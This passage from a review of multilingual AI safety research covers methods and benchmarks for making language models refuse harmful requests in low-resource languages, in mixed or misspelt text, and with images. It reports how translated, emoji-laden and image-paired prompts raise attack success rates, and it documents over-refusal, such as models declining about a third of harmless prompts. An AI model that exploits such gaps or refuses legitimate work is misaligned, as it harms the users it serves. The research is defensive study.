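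Yang and colleagues then freeze the model and train a small classifier on the hidden states at that layer to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The classifier adds less than 0.2% to the model's parameters. In the last stage they train the model, normally with KTO, to use the classifier's score as an additional input when responding. If the classifier labels a Swahili request as harmful, the model can produce the kind of refusal it learned in English, Chinese and Korean.

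Those three were the only training languages. The other seven test languages included Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. The unsafe response rates of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail were:

| Training | English | Korean | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 37% | 17% | 39% | 46% |
| SFT | 1% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 38% |
| DPO | 1% | 8% | 3% | 15% | 19% |
| KTO | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 19% |
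| LASA | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 8% |

The rates are almost all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The Swahili gap between SFT and LASA is far too large to be chance. The comparison with KTO is the most informative because LASA also ends with KTO training, and adding the classifier cut the Swahili rate from 19% to 8%. On translated prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama's rate after LASA was 16% in Swahili and 17% in Bengali. On the same prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili rate was still 25% after LASA, compared with 67% after SFT.

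The choice of layer strongly affects LASA's safety results. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama's bottleneck layer, the average unsafe rate over both test sets was 2.8%. With the last layer, it was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% for KTO without a classifier. MLC, however, gave its best safety results in the last layers. The two results are compatible because LASA needs a layer whose representations are already similar across languages, whereas MLC trains them to be similar.

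LASA did not reduce general ability. Average scores on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 48.5% to 50.0% for Llama and from 48.8% to 58.3% for Qwen. Qwen's gain is surprisingly large for a safety method and may come from the general instruction data that Yang and colleagues included in training.

### Computing a change to the weights

Sparse weight editing replaces training with a single calculation. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) first look for "safety neurons", units in a model that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They select a neuron if this difference is more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer, or if it is large compared with how much the neuron's response varies from prompt to prompt.

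Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but the effect varied. Liang and colleagues compared the neurons activated by each language and found a likely reason. The sets overlapped considerably among high-resource languages but much less for low-resource ones, and amplifying the English neurons does little if a Bengali prompt hardly activates them.

The method therefore changes the weights that feed those neurons, so that harmful prompts in other languages activate them as English prompts do. Let X_harmful be the inputs to the layer from harmful prompts in the other languages, X_harmless the inputs from harmless prompts, and W the current weights. G is the gap between the English activations and the ones that X_harmful produces now. The calculation finds the change ΔW that minimises

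‖X_harmful ΔW − G‖² + γ ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²

The first term closes the gap, the second keeps harmless prompts as they were, and the third keeps the change small. Liang and colleagues also restrict ΔW to a low rank, so it can act along only a few directions. They leave out the neurons' non-linear response so that a formula can give the best solution directly. That solution is exact for the simplified problem but approximate for the model.

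With a single weight, the answer is easy to work out:

Δw = x g / ( x² + γ s² + λ )

where x is the input from a harmful prompt, s the input from a harmless one and g the gap. Take x = 2, g = 1, γ = 1 and λ = 0.1. If the harmless prompt hardly uses this input, with s = 0.2, then Δw is 0.48. The harmful prompt's activation rises by 0.97, almost the whole gap, and the harmless prompt's by 0.10. If s is also 2, Δw is 0.25 and both activations rise by 0.49. The edit then closes only half the gap and pushes harmless prompts just as far towards refusal. With thousands of weights there are more ways to tell prompts apart, but the same limit applies.

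The calculation needs harmful and harmless prompts in each language and no responses. Liang and colleagues used translation software to produce both the prompts for the calculation and the 313 test prompts, in eight languages. They call the evaluation "zero-shot" because the test prompts are new, but all eight languages were part of the calculation, so it gives no evidence about unseen ones. They compared the method with MPO but not with SFT or DPO. These are counts of unsafe responses out of 313:

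| Model and language | Before | Weight editing | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

Bengali was usually the worst language, and on both Llama models the edit made Hebrew responses slightly less safe. MPO did better than the edit on the Qwen models, often by a wide margin. Using both gave the fewest unsafe responses in most cases, so the edit looks more useful as an addition to training than as a substitute for it.

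Scores in maths and general knowledge mostly changed by less than one percentage point, though the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, fell from 7.8% to 5.3% in maths. When Liang and colleagues removed the term for harmless prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, the maths score was 11.0% instead of 18.4%, and the model was no safer.

### One model with three Swahili failure rates

The published scores can't show which method is best, even when the papers appear to use the same test. Three papers tested Qwen2.5-7B on MultiJail in Swahili before applying their own safety training, with GPT-4o as the judge. Bu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 31%, Yang and colleagues 56%, and Qin and colleagues 99%.

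Much of this spread probably comes from how replies in poor Swahili are scored. Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as failures, and Qwen produces many of them. Bu and colleagues' results for MPO suggest the same explanation. After MPO training, Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili was only 0.3% on MultiJail, but just 4.4% of its Swahili responses on their other test set counted as safe. The model's safety is unlikely to differ that much between the two sets. More likely, it wrote nonsense, which the MultiJail judge could label "invalid" and the other judge, which scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 10, marked down.

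Garbled Swahili responses, like off-topic replies to romanised prompts, can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on how a study counts them. Studies can avoid both errors by reporting safe, unsafe and invalid responses separately, as Qin and colleagues do for Qwen's Swahili responses.

### What has to be true for English refusals to transfer

The methods need different data and have faced different tests of transfer:

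| Method | Text needed | Languages used | Test languages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | Translated harmful prompts | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili, Javanese |
| MLC | English prompts with response pairs; translated prompts | English and nine others | Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai, Vietnamese |
| LASA | Labelled prompts and responses in three languages; translated prompts to find the layer | English, Chinese, Korean | Seven, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese |
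| Weight editing | Translated harmful and harmless prompts | All eight | None |

Above all, these methods assume that the model already represents the non-English prompt well. If a harmful and a harmless request in Kurdish produce nearly the same hidden states, the model will refuse both or neither, however those states are linked to English refusals. The study by Aziz and colleagues gives some support for this assumption, since its models' hidden states still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages where the models often failed to refuse.

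LASA depends on this most directly, because its classifier takes its input from a layer that stays frozen while the classifier is trained. Yang and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained in English, Chinese and Korean recognised harmful Swahili prompts in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Accuracy rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and then levelled off. The fitted curve matches the data very closely, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can easily fit a handful of models from one family. The general pattern is still plausible, and it implies that LASA should improve as models handle more languages well, but can do little for a language a model handles poorly.

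Weight editing works only if harmful and harmless prompts produce different inputs to one set of neurons, as the single-weight example shows. MSD and MLC can partly create the representations they need because they train the model on non-English prompts. MSD also gives its teacher the English version of the prompt, so the target can be good even if the model handles Bengali poorly. The student must still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using only the Bengali text. A few thousand prompts are too few for it to learn a language, though they may teach it to recognise common kinds of harmful request.

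To refuse properly, a model must be able to write in the prompt's language as well as read it. Qwen3-8B reasoned safely about Swahili prompts but could not write the answer in Swahili. Safety training can't easily fix that, so a developer might do better to let such a model refuse in English.

The model's English responses also have to be safe enough to copy. Qwen2-0.5B gave unsafe responses to 224 of the 313 English prompts in Liang and colleagues' test, and to 176 after the edit. The Grok models that were least safe in English would be poor teachers for Bengali. MSD can also use a teacher language other than English. With Chinese, Qwen3-8B reached an average rate of 10.7%, close to the 9.9% with English.

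*MPO* defends transfer from a dominant language by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. This is reasonable for bomb-making but much less so for insults that depend on caste or religion. In the ten-language study of mixed prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered about three quarters of the culturally local questions harmfully even in English, so there are few English refusals to carry over for those questions.

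None of the main experiments in the four papers measures over-refusal. They test general ability with exam questions and school maths, which even an overcautious model has little reason to refuse. The risk of over-refusal probably differs between methods. LASA's classifier and the weight edit both use harmless prompts in their calculations, while MSD trains on prompts from a safety benchmark and MLC on pairs in which the safe response is always preferred. The Singlish experiment gives a good reason not to assume that over-refusal will stay low, because leaving out harmless prompts made wrongful refusals about thirty times as common.

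### Mixed, romanised and misspelt prompts

The four papers' main experiments also contain no prompts that mix languages, no Arabic or Bengali in Latin letters and no typing errors. Mixed text appears only in the training data for SDRRL, a baseline that Bu and colleagues reproduced using the code-switched examples called for in its original recipe. They tested it on ordinary translations, like every other method.

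The closest test to unusual writing used prompts written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, LASA's attack success rate was 3%, about the same as SFT's 4%. When a reader had to work out the meaning in several steps, the rate was 11% for LASA and 10% for SFT, while another preference method, ORPO, stayed at 4%. The advantage that LASA had in Swahili therefore disappeared with emoji prompts whose meaning was hard to recover, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

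Arabizi may belong to the difficult group, since models that could pick the meaning of an Arabizi request from four options often failed to write it out in Arabic. Phonetically spelt Hindi-English is more promising. In Llama-3-8B, simple classifiers trained on English correctly classified 99% of these prompts in layers 7 to 17, and LASA's bottleneck in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B is layer 14. A LASA classifier trained on standard text might therefore already recognise harmful Hindi-English prompts spelt this way. Testing this would need only a labelled set of harmful and harmless examples.

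## Building safety data in 44 languages from templates

Producing non-English training data in bulk is an alternative to the transfer methods, which try to manage with little of it. In October 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich released MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts in dozens of languages, and described it in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They started from 2,700 English prompts and had language models do nearly all of the work.

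### Why other languages have so little data

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and when they do, they cover only a few high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Native speakers write the best prompts, but the work is slow, costly and often unpleasant. Developers can't easily use a language model instead, because a well-aligned model tends to refuse even to translate a harmful prompt. When translation does work, it keeps the cultural references of the English prompt. For example, a question about Thanksgiving dinner stays about Thanksgiving when translated into Hindi, and a translated slur may be one that nobody in India uses.

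Earlier projects were limited in either languages or local content. The Aya project extended human-written data to more languages in 2024, and *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) described how hard it is to reconcile harms that are recognised everywhere with ones that depend on local context. MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* presents a dataset made for Arabic. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages, partly from native sources. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2025) has 15,000 prompts per language but covers only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adapted safety data to different cultures, but for training filters rather than chat models.

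### Separating the sentence from its sensitive terms

The ETH Zurich researchers split each prompt into a sentence frame and the few words that make it harmful. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, replaces those words with labelled slots and translates the frame. It then fills the slots again in the target language. A harmless sentence shows the steps:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| English prompt | I want to go to the wedding. What should I take? |
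| English frame | I want to go to EVENT. What should I take? |
| Spanish frame | Quiero ir a EVENT. ¿Qué debo llevar? |
| General term | Quiero ir al concierto. ¿Qué debo llevar? (a concert) |
| Local term | Quiero ir a la Guelaguetza. ¿Qué debo llevar? (a festival in Oaxaca, Mexico) |

In MSafeTemp, the general and local terms are harmful, and the model also writes a version of the frame with harmless terms. It rewrites the whole sentence each time because pasting words into slots produces bad grammar. In the example, "a" and "el concierto" must become "al concierto". Each frame also gets two paraphrases per language, and the model fills each of the three wordings with up to five sets of general terms. One English prompt can produce up to 15 harmful prompts in each language before any local terms are added.

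The local terms come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events and other things that matter where people speak it. Gemma wrote the cards and Gemini Flash 3.6 checked them. The researchers reviewed cards by hand only for a few languages they knew. A typical card in the training languages has 37 terms. A judge model accepts a term only if it makes sense in the frame, and it accepted one for 28% of the frames in those languages.

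Harmless terms are also hard to find for some frames. The judge rejected nearly half of the harmless versions in the training languages, and most of those were still unsafe. The researchers divide the accepted versions into requests that a model can answer in full and requests that have a legitimate purpose but where a full answer would still reveal something dangerous. They train on both kinds but measure over-refusal only on the first, where a refusal is clearly a mistake.

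GPT-OSS-120B, from a different model family than Gemma, judges the results. In an early version of the pipeline, a judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict, which caused most of the rejections at that stage. The researchers now ask the judge separate yes-or-no questions and combine the answers in code. They also dropped an automatic grammar check because most of the errors it flagged in German were false, so grammar depends largely on how well Gemma writes each language.

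### Two million prompts from 2,700

The released set has 1,841,915 prompts in 44 languages, with 1,473,095 for training and 368,820 for testing. The researchers made these from 2,500 prompts in an English collection called WildGuardMix. They made another 216,486 prompts, in 60 languages and for testing only, from 200 requests in HarmBench, the English test set mentioned earlier. The paper's introduction gives the size only as more than a million prompts.

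On average, each WildGuardMix prompt produced 737 others. The researchers kept all the prompts derived from the same original on one side of the split between training and testing, so a model can't score well on the test just by having seen a translation of the same request. They also checked whether Gemma kept reusing the same terms. It mostly didn't, although it often repeated certain first names, such as "Elena", which appears in 30 languages.

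The dataset therefore covers many languages and terms, but no more kinds of request than its English sources. A harm missing from those sources can appear only if a local term happens to introduce it. WildGuardMix also labels all but ten of the 2,500 prompts as adversarial, meaning they are worded to get around safety training. Such prompts are often long and contrived, unlike most of what people type into a chatbot.

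### What human readers made of it

The researchers asked safety specialists who were native or fluent speakers to rate small samples of the prompts. Fifteen completed forms in 11 languages gave 600 judgments of 440 different prompts. The raters found the writing natural (4.43 out of 5) and the cultural details fitting (4.46). They were less happy with the safety labels:

| Label in the dataset | Agreed | Disagreed | Unsure | Skipped |
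|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Harmless | 65.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |

Raters often thought that a softened or fictional version still had a harmful purpose. They rejected 19% of the harmless labels and were unsure about many of the rest, so this doesn't mean a third of those labels were wrong. Raters also applied different standards. The two Ukrainian raters agreed on only 27 of 40 prompts.

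The average combines very different results across languages. Raters endorsed 158 of 160 labels in English and German, but 311 of 440 (71%) in the other nine languages (Bosnian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Croatian, French, Greek, Serbian, Swiss German and Ukrainian). Nobody in the study checked Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Amharic, Swahili or Yoruba, where a model is more likely to write badly and where the researchers most wanted to improve safety. Results from one language may not carry over to another, since Hausa text, as described earlier, fell below a quality threshold that Swahili passed.

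Doubtful labels affect every over-refusal figure. Suppose 190 of 1,000 "harmless" prompts are actually harmful. A model that refused only those 190 would make no mistakes, yet its measured over-refusal rate would be 19%. A model with a measured rate of 6% would be answering at least 130 prompts it should refuse. The real share of wrong labels is uncertain, but a very low over-refusal rate on this test is not necessarily a good sign.

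### How open models did before any training

The researchers ran the prompts through leading open models and had GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judge the responses. These are the results from the HarmBench part, in per cent:

| Model | ASR, English original | ASR, English with new terms | ASR, translated | ASR, local terms | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
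| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Olmo looked perfectly safe in English but failed on more than one in eight translated prompts. Its failure rate was 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian. Llama showed the opposite pattern, failing on 13.0% of the English originals and 5.3% of the translations, much like the Grok models that did worst in English.

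Llama's fall comes more from the new sensitive terms than from the change of language. The translations differ from the English originals in both ways, but the third column isolates the effect of the terms because its prompts went through the same refilling in English. The new terms alone lowered Llama's rate by 5 points, and changing the language lowered it by another 2.7. For Olmo, the new terms made almost no difference, so nearly the whole rise comes with the change of language.

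The same correction applies to the earlier ratios of 2.4 to 4.4, which come from the WildGuardMix part and use the untouched English prompts as the baseline. With refilled English prompts as the baseline, the ratios fall to between 1.7 and 3.3, which is still a clear gap.

GPT-OSS-20B almost never gives an unsafe answer, but it refuses nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen3.5-27B is nearly as safe and refuses only a ninth as many harmless prompts, but it still refuses 17% of those from WildGuardMix.

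The exact rates depend on which model judges the responses. Two models from another family re-judged a sample of 5,000 responses from smaller models. They agreed only moderately with the original judge on what was unsafe, mainly because the original judge also counted partial answers and answers with both good and bad uses as unsafe. The gap between English and other languages mostly stayed in the same direction, so the comparisons within the table are more reliable than the exact rates.

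### Whether local terms find different failures

On HarmBench, local terms lowered the failure rate for most of the models, even though safety data contains few such terms. But the researchers had let Gemma reword the prompt around a local term, so they ran another test in 12 languages with the rest of the wording fixed. The kind of term made little difference on average in that test. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of prompts with general terms and 13.1% of those with local terms, and Olmo-3.1-32B did so for 14.0% and 13.3% respectively.

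The choice of terms did affect which requests succeeded. Fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with general or local terms succeeded with both. Of those that succeeded with only one kind, about 45% did so with local terms. In one German case, a smaller Olmo model refused all five versions with general terms but complied when the prompt named a real extremist movement.

The researchers conclude that translation alone can't find these failures. This claim needs another control, because results also vary a lot between general terms. With one fill per frame, 12.3% of HarmBench frames got an unsafe answer from Apertus-70B, but with all the available fills, 29.9% got at least one. Two separate batches of general terms would therefore also succeed on different requests. There would be good evidence that local terms matter in themselves only if local and general terms overlapped less in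 the requests they succeed on than two such batches do.

There is still a sensible case for including local slurs and extremist groups in the prompts, because a model should recognise them and a developer can't verify that it does using prompts that mention neither.

### Training on the data

For fine-tuning, the researchers combined about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with answers, and 1.85 million general instruction examples. The general examples received about three quarters of the training weight. The harmless prompts include 25,000 short requests that begin with words like "write" or "explain". Without these, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have been harmful, and a model might have learned to refuse short requests.

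DPO followed SFT in training. The safety figures in this table are averages over the 60 languages in the HarmBench part. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, both in English.

| Model and stage | ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 10.3% | 10.3% | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| after SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 61.7 | 51.4 |
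| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 21.5% | 2.7% | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| after SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 4.5% | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| after SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 63.6 | 68.5 |

SFT produced most of the safety improvement in all three models, but it also raised over-refusal. DPO then lowered over-refusal while keeping unsafe answers rare. Apertus ended up better than it started on both measures. Llama roughly returned to its original over-refusal rate, but Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless prompts as it did originally.

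### What DPO repaired

DPO could do this because of the pairs it trained on. Each fine-tuned model answered the training prompts several times, and a judge labelled the answers. A harmful prompt produced a pair only if the model had sometimes refused and sometimes complied. After SFT, Apertus hardly ever complied, so most harmful prompts produced no pair. For a harmless prompt, the helpful answer was "chosen" and a refusal was "rejected". If the model hadn't refused by itself, the researchers instructed it to.

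Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, 53,184 (91%) therefore came from harmless prompts. DPO mostly trained the model to stop refusing these prompts, and it corrected the over-refusal. The Singlish experiment used the same DPO formula with pairs only from harmful prompts. This caused over-refusal, and the model ended up refusing 69% of harmless prompts.

DPO mostly reduced hedging. Most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared when the researchers counted only complete refusals, so many of those responses must have been partial answers or heavily qualified ones. Such answers may be nearly as useless to a user as a refusal, but they are probably easier to correct.

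The repair looks weaker on harmless prompts from other sources. On OR-Bench, the English test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% after both stages, while Apertus's fell from 82.6% to 34.6%. The researchers' judge classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so much of Llama's increase could be justified if it was refusing those prompts, but the overall rate doesn't show which ones it refused.

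### The cost in mathematics

Apertus lost 12 points in mathematics and Llama more than 15, which is a serious drawback for a model that people also use for homework or accounts. The researchers suspect that the general instruction examples caused the drop, rather than the safety data. These examples replace part of the developers' original training and may be less effective for mathematics.

They also trained pretrained models on the safety data alone, and the results give this some support. Llama's mathematics score stayed at 56 and Olmo's rose from 75.4 to 80.8. A newer Apertus model's score fell from 67.6 to 66.8 with only safety data, but to 58.0 when the mix included the general examples. The older Apertus was an exception, losing about five points either way. A developer with better instruction data could probably avoid much of the loss, although nobody has shown this for a finished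 assistant.

Training on MSafeTemp also made Llama safer on MultiJail, a set of prompts from other researchers. Its average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for a version trained with *MPO* and 0.0% for one trained on RefusEU. RefusEU did best by this measure, but the comparison includes no harmless prompts, and the RefusEU model's score could be partly due to refusing too much.

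### Sixteen languages left out of training

The HarmBench part covers 16 languages that are missing from the training data, which allows a fair test of whether refusal spreads. The attack success rates with translated prompts were:

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 other languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
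| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Many of the 16 have a close relative among the trained languages. Catalan and Galician resemble Spanish, and Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian. But similarity between languages can't explain why Apertus also improved from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian.

Two African languages, Hausa and Zulu, did much worse. Apertus went from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, even though the training data included Swahili, which is related to Zulu. This fits the pattern for the transfer methods, which depend on how well a model already represents a language.

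For harmless requests in the 16 languages, the average over-refusal rate fell from 6.9% to 5.7% for Apertus but rose from 4.0% to 6.8% for Llama and from 2.3% to 14.1% for Olmo. Only Apertus improved on both kinds of error, though its over-refusal rose from 3.4% to 12.3% in Basque and from 3.5% to 12.0% in Irish. Some languages had few usable responses, so the figures for individual languages are rough.

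This is nonetheless some of the best evidence so far that refusal can spread to languages missing from a model's safety training. It covers translated, correctly spelt prompts from the same pipeline as the training data.

### What the data leaves out

MSafeTemp contains only single-message text prompts, with no images or speech. The researchers require each prompt to read naturally in its language, because otherwise they would be measuring translation quality. This is reasonable, but it means that no step in the pipeline deliberately produces the typos, phonetic spellings or romanised text that people actually type. Hindi and Arabic each appear as one language, without a separate version in Latin letters.

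The data also has no category for mixed-language prompts. A judge checks that each translated frame stays in the target language, which discourages mixing. The instructions for human raters did say that dialect and code-switching aren't automatically errors, but this only stopped raters from marking such text down. Some mixing occurs by accident because names of software and drugs are often the same everywhere, but an English product name in a Thai sentence is very different from Hinglish.

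Swiss German is a partial exception on spelling because it has no official standard and people write it much as they speak it. But one model wrote all the Swiss German in MSafeTemp, so the spelling probably varies less than it does among real writers.

### A proposal for misspelt and mixed pairs

The matched pairs could nevertheless be a good starting point for such data. The following is a proposal, which *How I Aligned Your Model* does not test. After a harmful prompt and its harmless partner have passed all the checks, a program would alter both in the same way. For the Spanish frame, the harmless partner could take these forms:

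| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard | Quiero ir al concierto. ¿Qué debo llevar? |
| Typing errors | Quiero ir al conceirto. ¿Qué debo lelvar? |
| Spelt by sound | Kiero ir al concierto. ¿Ké debo yevar? |
| Mixed with English | Quiero ir al concert. ¿Qué debo llevar? |

Altering both partners matters because a model will use any clue that predicts the right response. Let r_harmful be the share of harmful prompts that the program alters and r_harmless the share of harmless ones. With equal numbers of both,

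P(harmful | altered) = r_harmful / (r_harmful + r_harmless)

If the program alters 10% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, the share of altered prompts that are harmful is 1, and the model can learn to refuse anything misspelt. If it alters 10% of each, the share is 0.5, and the model can't use misspellings to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers' short harmless requests guard against the same kind of shortcut.

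The dataset wouldn't have to grow to include altered prompts. The fine-tuning mix has about 200,000 harmful and 200,000 harmless prompts. If half of each stayed in standard form and the rest were split evenly among the three altered forms, each altered form would have about 33,000 harmful and 33,000 harmless prompts, or roughly 750 of each per language.

Misspellings and language mixing would have to be added after the existing judge's check, because the judge would reject a mixed sentence for leaving the target language. A second check would then test only whether the prompt had kept its meaning. One wrong key can turn "rice" into "ride", and such an error could make the label wrong when a prompt's safety depends on a term of one to three words. Copying spellings and mixing from real messages would be better than swapping words at random, as it is for all synthetic mixed text.

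The DPO stage could also use the altered prompts. If a model refused a harmless message because of its spelling, that refusal would become the rejected response in a preference pair. This might help more than training on altered text alone, which left the small Russian-English filter with many false alarms.

To test whether the training generalises, researchers would leave all examples of one form, such as romanised Hindi, out of training, then compare how often the model refuses harmful prompts and their harmless partners in that form. A model that refused 80% of the harmful prompts would have learned to recognise the request if it refused only 5% of the harmless partners, but would mostly be reacting to the spelling if it refused 60% of them.

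## Images and text together in ten languages

A picture can make an ordinary question harmful. "How do I make this?" is fine under a photograph of a cake but not under one of a bomb. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, need to recognise harm in either part, whatever language the user writes in. Most safety tests for these models are in English, while most multilingual tests have no images.

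Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) built *Lingua-SafetyBench*, a set of 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. In July 2026, Enyi Shi, the first author, and colleagues used part of this set to test a training method that changes a tiny fraction of a model's parameters and needs safe responses only in English.

### Harm in the image and harm in the text

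The benchmark sorts the pairs by whether most of the harm comes from the image or the question. In 49,440 pairs it comes from the image, and the question would be harmless on its own. A third of these images show only a picture, a third show a harmful phrase as black text on white, and a third show a picture with the phrase underneath. In the other 51,000 pairs, the question is harmful and the image is a related but harmless scene, such as an ordinary office for a question about fraud.

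GPT-5 wrote many of the questions, an image generator drew many of the pictures, and the rest came from older test sets. For each language, Shi and colleagues translated the questions and redrew the phrases in that language's script. At least two people reviewed each of the 145,440 candidate pairs. They rejected 45,000 and corrected 18% of those they kept.

The main test covered 11 open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-5 labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 93% of a large sample. These are the attack success rates in per cent, with each Qwen row averaging two or three sizes:

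| Model | Harm in image, English and Chinese | Harm in image, other eight | Harm in text, English and Chinese | Harm in text, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 28.9 | 24.8 | 36.4 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.3 | 29.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 24.8 | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
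| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 35.7 |
| Average | 34.4 | 31.7 | 44.1 | 47.9 |

Across all ten languages, the models failed on 47% of the pairs with harmful text and 32% of those with harmful images. The two halves of the benchmark contain different requests, so this gap doesn't show that harmful text is the greater danger. Failure rates can vary greatly with the source of the requests. In English and Chinese, MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave unsafe answers to 13% of the harmful questions from one older test set and 74% of the newly generated ones. The benchmark's "economic harm" category includes gambling and payday lending, which are legal in many places, and not every developer would want a model to refuse such requests.

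The success rate also depended on the form of the image. It was 21% for pictures alone, 35% for drawn phrases, and 40% for pictures with phrases. Models probably understand an image better when it includes words that name what it shows.

### Opposite gaps between languages

Across all pairs, the average attack success rate was 39.3% in English and Chinese and 40.0% in the other eight languages. The averages are close, but harmful images succeeded 2.7 percentage points more often in English and Chinese, while harmful text succeeded 3.8 points more often in the other languages.

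Shi and colleagues suggest that when the harm depends on the image, models give more harmful answers in English and Chinese because they are better at reading the image and connecting it to the question in those languages. In one example, a model answers the English version of a request but misreads the Arabic one and writes about something else. When the harm is in the question, models usually understand it in all ten languages, and differences in refusal training matter more.

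The explanation for images is plausible, but the scoring can't confirm it. The judge's instructions include the question and the response but not the image, and allow only two labels, so an answer about the wrong subject counts as safe, just like a refusal. A separate label for off-topic answers, like the one in the Arabizi tests, would show how much of the apparent safety comes from misunderstanding. Studies of text rendered as images also have mixed findings. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, found that this format lowers refusal most in lower-resource languages, while Malik and colleagues found that some models can hardly read non-English text in images.

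Two of the seven model families don't fit the pattern. Gemma-3 was less safe in English and Chinese for both kinds of harm, and Qwen3-VL was less safe in the other languages for both. The average gaps are also small given that the judge model's verdicts differ from people's about 7% of the time, and slightly more often in Finnish and Norwegian than in English. However, verdicts from a second judge model, Qwen-Guard, showed both gaps in the same directions, so one judge's errors are unlikely to explain them.

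The benchmark unusually counts only English and Chinese as high-resource, and groups French, German, Japanese and Spanish, which have plenty of training text, with Finnish and Norwegian. The two groups' results overlap for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose attack success rate with harmful text was 59% in Russian, 61% in both English and Spanish, 63% in Chinese and 77% in Finnish. The benchmark has no language with as little training text as Swahili or Javanese, the languages in which text-only safety training has often worked worst.

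### The effect of a harmless picture

One might expect the pairs with harmful text to work like a text-only test, since their pictures are innocent. To check, Shi and colleagues removed the picture or replaced it with random noise, and tested InternVL, Llama and MiniCPM again:

| Image shown with the harmful question | English and Chinese | Other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 28.2% |
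| Random noise | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Related harmless picture | 43.8% | 47.9% |

In English and Chinese, adding a related picture more than doubled the attack success rate. Part of the rise may come from the wording, because GPT-5 had rewritten the questions to fit their pictures. A model that sees no picture, or only noise, may reply that it can't find what the user is asking about, and that reply would count as safe. A fairer comparison would use questions that make sense without the picture. Until someone runs that comparison, developers shouldn't assume that a model's refusal rate on text alone will hold when users attach images.

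### The widening gap in the Qwen series

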